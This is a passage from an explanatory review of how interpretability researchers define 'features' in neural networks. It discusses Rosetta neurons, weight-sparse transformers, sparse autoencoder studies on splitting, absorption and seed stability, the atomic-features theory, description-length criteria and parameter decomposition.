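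The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a hundred times as many neurons, a model would have 10 to 25 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall to between a tenth and a quarter of what it was. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend.

The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed unselective or became less selective. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's effect on the output was concentrated on a few tokens. For one family of image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether the responses reflected a single coherent visual feature. The share of yes answers rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest. This measure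 depends on what GPT-5.4 counts as a single feature, which reintroduces the circularity. The measure for language models avoids that problem, but it covers only a neuron's effect on the output, so it could miss a neuron that responds to a mixture of features.

A single neuron can cleanly represent a fairly specialised property, as one neuron in Pythia-6.9B shows. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. They measured the selection by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the selected functions that were JavaScript) with sensitivity (the share of the JavaScript functions that were selected). The neuron scored 0.98 out of a possible 1. Another neuron that also fires on JavaScript, but has no counterpart in other models, scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 from random selection. The researchers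 chose the first neuron as a case study, so it doesn't show what Rosetta neurons are usually like.

To explain the trend, they treat features as competing for a limited supply of clean neurons. The r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. Cleaning a neuron helps less the cleaner it already is, and the total amount of cleaning available to a network is proportional to its number of neurons, N. The best allocation gives clean neurons to a number of features proportional to N^(1/β), which grows more slowly than N. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 2 and 1.4. As N grows, the features that already have clean neurons get even cleaner ones, and the next features in the ranking begin to get theirs.

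This is close to the 2022 footnote, in which each feature eventually gets a neuron but no network has enough neurons for all of them. The Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data, provide some direct support. In the larger models, the strongest activations of Rosetta neurons shifted from general prose towards code and mathematics, as one would expect if rarer properties gain neurons at larger sizes. However, this shift is a total over many neurons. A more direct test of the definition would be to follow a property spread over polysemantic neurons in a small model into a larger model and see whether it gets its own neuron, but nobody has yet done this.

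Like the toy networks, the explanation also leaves open what counts as a feature, because it starts with a ranked list of features and gives no criterion for being on it. And it assumes that mixtures differ between networks, so that only clean neurons recur, but the earlier experiments on features that occur together suggest that this may not always hold.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) took 1,000 random neurons from each of several sizes of model and found that they became less monosemantic as size increased. This is consistent with the earlier results, because most random neurons would belong to the majority without counterparts in other models, and Dravid and colleagues also found that this majority becomes less selective. Both findings are evidence against the hope that a large network's neurons will be clean on average, but the definition requires only that each feature gets a clean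 neuron at some size.

### Networks with few connections

Instead of training a larger network, researchers can train one in which superposition is harder. If a feature is spread over many neurons, a later neuron needs a connection to each of them to use it. Forcing most of the weights to zero leaves each neuron with few connections, so each feature should end up in fewer neurons. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained this way. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller on average than in ordinary models with a comparable training loss. Removing only that part from the complete model severely damaged its performance, so the model needed those neurons for the task.

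A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. We would expect this if the two neurons a weight connects usually have one meaning each.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a network without superposition, even one that performed poorly, could serve as a reference for studying ordinary networks. The OpenAI researchers took a step in this direction by training sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps between the activation vectors of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary model. Researchers could use a bridge to investigate whether a neuron in the sparse model corresponds to something in the ordinary one.

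It is less clear that the sparse model counts as the larger network in the definition. It was trained differently from an ordinary network, and limiting its connections may favour properties that can be computed with only a few. If a large ordinary network and a sparse one had neurons for different properties, the definition wouldn't settle which properties were features. The same doubt applies to the subject of the next section, using an SAE in place of the larger network and treating its latents as neurons.

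### A ready-made stock of properties

Lewis Smith objected in his 2024 essay that the definition makes sense only if the input already comes divided into properties, each of which a large network could assign a neuron. He doubts that the world divides naturally in this way. Dogs could be one property or a combination of all the breeds. A defender could answer that dogs are a feature if large networks have a neuron for them. But medium-sized networks might have a neuron for dogs that larger ones replace with separate neurons for greyhounds, poodles and so on. Dogs would then be a feature under the footnote's wording, which requires only that some size is large enough. They would not be one if every network above a certain size must have the neuron, as the example of curve detectors suggests.

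Smith also questions whether a network must have a separate representation of everything it has learned. A chess-playing network could move knights correctly because of many small tendencies encoded in its weights, with no neuron or direction that represents the rule for how knights move. Making the network larger might improve these tendencies without producing a neuron for the rule. This is a problem for anyone who wants features to account for everything a network can do, but it isn't a counterexample to the definition, which would imply that the rule is not a feature.

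Elhage and colleagues did not present the definition as final, and thought it important not to commit to one too early. They referred to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose *Proofs and Refutations* describes how mathematicians kept revising their definition of a polyhedron. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, because their results about when a network uses superposition follow from the sparsity and importance of the entries of x, regardless of what those entries represent. But the mathematicians in Lakatos's book revised their definitions because someone could produce a solid, such as one shaped like a picture frame, for which an accepted theorem failed. Nobody can produce a similar counterexample to the 2022 definition until its supporters specify the size, training and architecture of the larger network, and say how they would recognise a neuron that represents only one property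 of the input.

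## Autoencoders of many sizes: a feature as a sparse latent variable

An SAE can stand in for the larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined, with the SAE's latents as the neurons. Many researchers who train SAEs use a simpler definition. They assume that activation vectors are sums of many variables, only a few of which are active on any input, and they call those variables the features. By this definition, an SAE succeeds if its latents match the features.

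Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding, which describes data as sums of a few elements from a learned list. In the best-known example, from 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for photographs of natural scenes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse coding could explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, the kind of cell that Hubel and Wiesel tested with slits of light. But Olshausen and Field's code described photographs, while an SAE describes what a network does with its inputs, so the elements of the two codes may not be the same kind of thing.

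### Three readings

"The sparse variables behind the activations" could mean any of these:

- the causes in the world that produced the data, such as a tree in front of a camera;
- the variables that generate the activation vectors, meaning the strengths in the sum that makes up each vector;
- whatever latents an SAE returns.

The causes in the world, the variables in a network and the latents in an SAE can differ. Suppose that a network learns from photographs in which nearly every tree stands beside a sidewalk. Trees and sidewalks are separate causes in the world, but the network might have a variable for each or one for both. Even if it has two, an SAE might return a single latent for "tree beside a sidewalk", because its objective penalizes total strength. If the tree direction is (1, 0) and the sidewalk direction is (0, 1), a photograph with both at strength 1 requires a total strength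 of 2 with separate latents, but only 1.41 with one latent that points halfway between them.

The last reading is the operational one, since anyone can train an SAE and list its latents. But it makes "SAEs find features" true by definition. The reading about causes is circular, because we can't apply it without first deciding what the world's causes are, including whether trees are one cause or oaks and elms are two.

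The reading about activation vectors needs a rule for choosing the right sum, because many different sums produce the same vectors. Choosing the sum that an SAE finds when it has the right number of latents would be circular if the right number is the number of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered a real network's true concepts, because nobody has a list of them. It proposes checking instead whether separately trained SAEs agree. If they disagree, at least one of them hasn't found the right variables. But they might also agree and all be wrong, for example if each has a single latent for "tree beside a sidewalk" when the tree and the sidewalk are separate variables.

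### What changes with size

Researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would provide a definitive list of a network's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the features on such a list canonical units, meaning that they are unique, complete and atomic (they don't break down into smaller units).

One reason for doubt was feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one that fired on the letters in base64 text, one on the digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text characters. If features are whatever an SAE returns, base64 is one feature or three, depending on the size of the SAE.

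Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In a procedure they call stitching, they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant that the combined SAE represented the same information twice. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error.

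Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the difference for the second-smallest SAE was 0.29.

A list of 768 latents is unsurprisingly incomplete. A more serious problem is that some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in smaller ones, and so seemed to be combinations of them. To investigate, Leask's group trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE whose data are the directions of another SAE's latents. It had 2,304 entries for reconstructing 49,152 directions, and used about four for each. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. When shown descriptions of the entries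 for one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked out that latent's description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

This shows that the directions share meaningful parts, but it is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is a compound. The direction for Einstein might lie close to those for scientists because they are related, even if the network also has a separate variable for him. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the unexplained variance could include such a variable.

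Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a list that is both complete and atomic, because small SAEs miss some features and large ones combine several into one latent. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. The next section covers a proposal to choose it by the length of the resulting code. They studied only two models and did not test very large SAEs such as those Anthropic trained on Claude.

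### Absorption

A latent for something general can also fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named this effect absorption, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the lion latent's direction already includes the part that means "starts with L", the SAE can rebuild the vector just as well with the general latent off, using one fewer active latent. The general latent then fires on L-words except "lion" and any others that have their own latents.

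*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports measurements from SAEs trained on one of Google's models. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for inputs that begin with "a" fired on 96 per cent of inputs that begin with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, its closest equivalent fired on only 24 per cent of them, and a separate "ab" latent fired on 87 per cent.

Absorption could help explain why the latents that Anthropic tested on Claude, such as the one for brain sciences, had poor sensitivity. It also distinguishes two of the readings of "feature", because a network might represent "starts with L" as a variable that is active on every L-word, while the SAE's latent for it is inactive on some L-words for no apparent reason.

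### Different seeds

Researchers choose an SAE's size for a reason, but the random seed, which determines its initial weights, is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents. Since latents are in no particular order, they paired those of one SAE with those of the other using an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

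Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared just 30 per cent.

At least one of the unmatched latents was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.865 out of 1. The other SAE had no similar latent. The algorithm paired this one with a latent (similarity 0.10) that fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

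Some kinds of SAE are more stable across seeds. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared, but they used smaller SAEs of an older design that penalises the total strength of the latents. Paulo and Belrose found that this design agreed more across seeds than TopK, a newer design that allows a fixed number of latents to be active. Longer training increased the overlap, and more latents reduced it. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

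This undermines the view that a feature is whatever an SAE returns. Two laboratories that followed the same recipe with different seeds would disagree about more than half of the features. They could agree on a seed, but then whether a model has a feature for Supreme Court citations would depend on an arbitrary number unrelated to the model.

The disagreement may matter less than it appears to from these figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another training run. Most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

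In an artificial example with known features, Gerasimov's group also found that different SAEs could recover the same low-dimensional subspace but divide it into different latents. For instance, two SAEs might both cover the circle of weekdays with latents, but at different angles, so that few of the latents match even though both SAEs have found the same plane. In such cases the plane seems a better candidate for the feature than any single latent.

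Even SAEs that agree on every direction can disagree about which latents are active, as with the two readings of the vector (3, 4) in the first section. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some lists of directions, this is unavoidable because for any encoder, another can rebuild the inputs just as accurately while activating different latents on some of them. They also showed that the activation strengths are nearly unique under certain conditions. Directions that are active on the same inputs, or on any two inputs taken together, should be close to perpendicular, and features should occur in varied combinations. They designed a modified SAE with such conditions in mind, and it was more stable than the standard one.

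### Atoms and the word "sidewalktree"

If SAEs disagree, there may be no correct set of features, or there may be one that they find only in part. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue for the second possibility in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that every vector the model produces is exactly a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a list of M, with each direction scaled by a strength. The strengths must be non-negative and recoverable from the vector, as discussed in the section on directions.

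Their first theorem concerns rival lists that describe the same vectors exactly. It assumes that the inputs are rich, which means roughly that every combination of K atoms occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Then:

- no rival can describe every input with fewer than K directions;
- a rival with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K of them for some input;
- a rival with the same M and K is the original list in a different order.

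Peng and colleagues explain the idea by comparing directions to words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word in the dictionary and a word in each description, but only as long as trees and sidewalks appear together. To describe a tree in a field without the word "tree", they have to invent "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words for one thing. In the earlier coordinates, "sidewalktree" points along (1, 1) and "nosidewalk" along (0, −1), and only their sum gives a tree, (1, 0).

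This gives the reading about activation vectors the rule that it lacked. By the theorem, at most one list can satisfy both the postulate and the richness condition. A feature can therefore be defined as an entry in that list, and nobody has to know in advance how many features there are. The definition isn't circular, but it may not apply to anything, because the theorem doesn't show that any network satisfies the postulate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be taken as evidence against the postulate.

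Choosing the right number of latents for an SAE requires knowing M. The second theorem, called the recovery principle, covers SAEs with too few latents. If such an SAE allows the right number of active latents and comes close to the lowest possible error, it recovers the most common atoms in its training data, and larger SAEs recover more of them. The SAE is certain to recover an atom that occurs often enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit.

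The guarantee is weak. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The number of atoms guaranteed then grows only with the square root of the SAE's size. An SAE four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms, so the guaranteed share of its latents halves. The theory doesn't require the remaining latents to match anything in another SAE, so it is consistent with the differences between seeds.

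### Recovering a known list

Researchers can test whether SAEs find the right features by training them on artificial data whose features are already known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors and gave each one the correct number of latents and the correct average number active at a time, which nobody could do for a real network.

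When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine of more than 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. The directions could therefore be recovered from the data, but the other three designs rebuilt the vectors fairly well from sums of different directions.

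In a more realistic test, some directions were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

The second result fits the recovery principle, which predicts that SAEs will find the common atoms first. The first result shows a gap between the theorem and practice, since the theorem covers only SAEs whose error is close to the minimum, and training may not get that far. A definition based on the best possible list could be sound even if most SAEs fail to find that list, but researchers would then need another way to tell which latents belong on it.

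### Tests with up to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. They trained SAEs on the vectors for 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the number of latents from 512 to 131,072.

If small SAEs find common atoms, larger SAEs should find the same ones. For each latent in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, they looked for a latent with a similar direction in each of the five larger SAEs, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7. In the Gemini model, 73 per cent of the latents had a match in every larger SAE, compared with 69 per cent in the other model. When they matched latents by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60 per cent for the Gemini model and 66 per cent for the other.

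These numbers are much higher than the 30 and 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies made different comparisons. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs of the same size and required the encoder weights to match as well. Peng's group looked for a fairly small SAE's latents in larger SAEs, and the theory predicts that a small SAE's list will contain a higher proportion of common atoms.

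The next prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the atoms common in both. Peng's group split the texts in various ways, such as separating Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions had matches across datasets. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the median was 1 per cent and the maximum 15. Similarity between the texts therefore doesn't explain the overlap by itself, because principal component analysis would then have found more matches too.

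The last prediction is that a general latent lost as SAEs get larger should come back when they get larger still. According to the theory, absorption and splitting happen when an SAE has too few latents. A small SAE has one latent for a whole family, such as everything that begins with "a". A medium-sized one has latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which includes part of the general direction, and the general latent disappears or stops firing on some of the family. A large enough SAE has room for the general latent as well as the specific ones. The general latent for "a" did come back in the SAE with 131,072 latents, where a single latent again fired on 95 per cent of the inputs that begin with "ab". Across families of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best on average in the two largest sizes.

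However, Peng's group had also allowed more latents to be active at once in the larger SAEs, from 32 in the small ones to 128 in the largest. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many as the largest, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared. They infer that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This is compatible with the theory, which requires the right sparsity, but the return of the "a" latent can't be attributed to size alone.

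The theory also offers an answer to Leask's group. On this account, compound latents such as "Einstein" occur because of limits on how many latents an SAE has or how many can be active, and they would separate if both limits were high enough. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, also in San Francisco, near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Peng and colleagues suggest that such latents are similar because each includes the same atom for the region, and that the similarity should fade as the limits rise. Something similar happened with two-letter prefixes such as "ab". The median cosine between their latents fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

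They broke down the mixed latents of small SAEs by treating the latents of their largest SAE as atoms. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and the largest SAE had separate latents for these. The example is persuasive evidence that this one latent is mixed. But treating the largest SAE's latents as atoms assumes part of what the theory is meant to establish, and a still larger SAE might divide them again.

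### What the theory assumes

The uniqueness theorem's richness condition requires every combination of active atoms to be possible. With 1,000 atoms and 10 active at a time, there are about 3 × 10²³ combinations. Some are presumably impossible, because no text is written entirely in English and also entirely in Japanese. The recovery principle requires less, mainly that no atom always accompanies another.

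Even this fails for hierarchies. The largest Gemini SAE had a latent for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns, and every text about potatoes is about food. Peng and colleagues proved a separate version of the recovery principle for simple hierarchies, but it identifies only when each atom is active, not its exact direction, because one can subtract some of the food direction from the potato direction and make up the difference by activating the food latent more strongly.

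The assumption about sparsity is also idealised. The theorems assume that K is neither too high nor too low, although simulations by Peng's group suggest that SAEs tolerate some error in K. The postulate also requires an exact sum, whereas real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error.

Finally, both models in the tests produce one vector per text, and their training encourages that vector to capture what the text is about. Most SAE research studies the layers inside a model that predicts text. These layers also have to carry information that later layers use. Nobody has yet tested the predictions on these layers, which Peng and colleagues call a natural next step.

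### Latents from untrained networks

A network's activation vectors depend on both the network and the text it reads, so any sparse variables an SAE finds in them might come from either. To investigate this, Heap's group trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers of a similar size. In one version they kept the trained word embeddings, and in another they randomised those too. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

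A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then judged from each label alone whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scores for trained and random networks differed more in small models. In many cases, standard measures of reconstruction were also similar for the two kinds of network.

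Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying by a matrix of weights W preserves this structure. If the input is x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the output is

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, even if W is random. Their small experiments also suggest that a random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

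If the definition is about activation vectors, the latents of a random transformer may count as its features, because its vectors could be sums of sparse variables. But the network didn't learn them. Sparse variables can come straight from the text, so anyone who wants features to explain what training put into a network needs a further condition.

One of Heap and colleagues' measures did show a difference between trained and random networks, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones. The measure was how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, latents fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent topics and not just words. The measure is crude, because the control's latents, which had no meaning, also had a wide spread. Chess gives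 clearer evidence of learned structure. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap's group suggests that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the input the way words are.

Comparing different networks doesn't settle the question either. Peng's group matched latents between the largest SAEs from its two embedding models by when they fired, and about 11,000 had counterparts with a correlation of at least 0.7. The matched latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and the plant genus milkvetch. Such specific matches are unlikely to be accidental, but both SAEs received the same texts, so the matches may reflect the topics of those texts rather than features the networks share.

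Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. Using a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they trained some SAEs whose directions stayed fixed at random values, some whose encoder weights did, and some whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures:

| | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
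|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines were only partly random. When the directions were fixed, the encoder could still learn when to use each one, and with tens of thousands available, there would be a suitable one for almost any purpose. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to gain a substantial learned component. The results therefore show that a latent can have a good label, and even be useful for editing the model's answers, when much of its direction is random, but they don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

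## Coloured shapes: a feature as part of the shortest description

If many dictionaries can describe the same activation vectors, one option is to choose the dictionary that describes them in the fewest bits and define a feature as an entry in it. An example from Lewis Smith's 2024 essay tests this definition. A network receives circles, triangles and squares that are red, blue or green, and represents each item as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. An SAE with six latents could learn the three colours and the three shapes, while an SAE with nine could learn each combination, such as "red circle". Smith regards the six as the real features and the nine as memorised combinations, but an SAE's objective favours the nine because each item then needs one active latent instead of two.

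### Counting the bits

Picking one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits on average. The description length of a collection of activation vectors has two parts:

description length = bits for the dictionary + bits for encoding the data

Suppose the vectors have 100 dimensions and each coordinate of a direction takes 8 bits to write down, so each direction takes 800 bits. Latents are either on or off, and all nine kinds of item are equally common. With six directions, a code that allows any two to be active has to distinguish 15 pairs, which takes 3.91 bits per item. With nine directions and one active, it takes 3.17 bits. The nine-direction dictionary takes 2,400 more bits to write down but saves 0.74 bits per item, so it gives the shorter description after about 3,260 items.

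However, no item is both red and blue, or both a circle and a square. A code that takes this into account needs to pick only one of three colours and one of three shapes, which also costs 3.17 bits. Six directions then always win:

| Total bits | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Six directions, any two active | 8,707 | 43,869 |
| Nine directions, one active | 10,370 | 38,899 |
| Six directions, one colour and one shape | 7,970 | 36,499 |

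The activation vectors are the same in every row, so whether the layer has six features or nine depends on the coding language. Once someone has chosen a language, the definition is operational. It also isn't circular, because comparing two description lengths doesn't require a list of the true features.

One could try to make the choice of language less arbitrary by also counting the bits needed to describe the language. If stating the rule "one colour and one shape" takes 50 bits, the rule saves that many bits after 68 items, and the description with six directions is still 2,350 bits shorter than the one with nine. But someone has to think of the rule first, and no general procedure can find the shortest possible description of a set of data.

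### One latent for every data point

The criterion addresses a problem with SAEs. A wide enough SAE could give every activation vector in the data its own latent. It would have no reconstruction error and only one active latent per input, but it would explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character with a perfect memory, who gives every number its own name and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

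Description length penalises such a dictionary. If each of 10,000 items had its own latent, the dictionary alone would take 8 million bits.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between SAEs in this way. They imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend, who receives the SAE's decoder once and then the active latents for each token. If L latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, one token costs at most about

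L × (B + log₂ D) bits

They applied the formula to a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 coordinates of the activation vector directly. For the other extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits needed to pick one of those latents by the 7 bits for its strength, whereas the formula adds them, giving 2,006. The SAE still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller, and the comparison already favours the SAE because it reproduces the vectors only approximately, explaining 93 per cent of their variance.

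The formula also leaves out the dictionary, on the grounds that its size stays fixed as the data grow. That is reasonable for an ordinary SAE but not for one that memorises the data, since its dictionary grows with them. An SAE that had memorised a billion activation vectors would need only 30 bits to pick one and 7 for its strength, far fewer than 1,405. It would therefore score better unless the formula also counted the bits needed to describe the dictionary, or the SAE also had to work on vectors it hadn't seen.

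### Strokes and digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They set a maximum error on test images and calculated which of the SAEs that met it gave the shortest description. In the widest SAEs, the latents looked almost like whole digits from the collection. Few were active at once, but it took many bits to identify which ones. In the narrowest, the latents were small fragments, and each image needed many of them. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

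The result is encouraging because the method found strokes without being designed to look for them. But the SAEs described the images themselves, so the strokes are features of handwriting. The experiment doesn't test whether the shortest description of a network's activations identifies what the network uses.

The paper also uses description length to decide when a latent should split. Suppose that two properties, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer latents active on average. Encoding each latent separately gives these costs per input:

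| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both in 1% of inputs) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| A and B usually together (both in 8% of inputs) | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

By this calculation, description length favours splitting only if the combination is common enough. But a code that described A and B jointly would need only 0.680 bits in the second case, so the two latents would give the shorter description.

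Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately so that people can understand each one without considering all the others, which they call independent additivity. This is a good reason for choosing a code, but it comes from the limits of human memory rather than from the network. It also doesn't guarantee the answer Smith wanted. If each latent in his example has its own on/off code, six latents take 5.51 bits per item and nine take 4.53, so nine give a shorter total description after about 2,450 items.

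They do allow some latents to depend on others. If a "bird" latent can be active only when an "animal" latent is, the code can omit "bird" whenever there is no animal. This code is always shorter than one with separate latents for birds and for other animals, but more latents are active on average, so training an ordinary SAE does not favour such a hierarchy.

### Describing the computation

Even an ideal description of the activation vectors for the coloured shapes would not show how the network uses them. Suppose two networks produce identical vectors at this layer. In one, the next layer has six neurons, three for the colours and three for the shapes. In the other, it has nine, one for each combination. Any description of the vectors fits both networks equally well. But removing the weights that detect red would disrupt the first network's processing of every red item, whereas removing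 one neuron's weights in the second would affect only one combination, such as red circles.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore applied the principle to the weights. An SAE compresses a collection of activation vectors, whereas they wanted to compress the causal process that produces the network's output. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. The components have to meet three demands:

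- Faithfulness: they add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- Simplicity: each uses as little machinery as possible. The measure is based on rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix reads from, added up over the layers.

The pentagon network from *Toy Models of Superposition* has a matrix W with five columns, one for each input feature. W is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. Each of these matrices has rank one, and if only feature 1 is present, only the first matrix matters. The method should find these five components. Standard matrix factorisations couldn't find them, because they give at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

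The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input. It then runs the network with only the top contributors and trains them to reproduce the original output. In the pentagon network, the components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine of 0.998) but were about 11 per cent too short. This result required a special adjustment to the method, and training was brittle.

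A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, so each function is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps compute several functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of another function. It did the same, with more errors, when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

### Mechanisms and the features that activate them

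Braun and colleagues use the word "mechanisms" for network components that meet the three demands, and suggest defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". They argue that this avoids the problems with the three definitions of 2022, because it refers to neither people nor a larger network, and it counts "cat or car" as a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

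As with the curve detectors and the clocks, someone still has to decide which property activates a mechanism when several occur together. Some mechanisms may also have no corresponding feature. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in an algorithm rather than representations of the input, and a step that the network performs on every input isn't activated by any particular property.

Requiring faithfulness does give some protection against memorisation. Suppose a layer performs one simple linear operation. A method that only has to reproduce the layer's outputs can keep adding narrower latents, each for a more specific kind of input. But parameter components have to add up to the layer's weights, which leaves less freedom to invent new ones.

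In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested this with a successor to the method. They split each weight matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents and trained a function to predict how important each subcomponent is on a given input. During training, they repeatedly weakened the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and required the output to stay the same. This is stricter than removing them all at once, because if two subcomponents have opposite effects, removing both could leave the output unchanged even though removing only one would change it.

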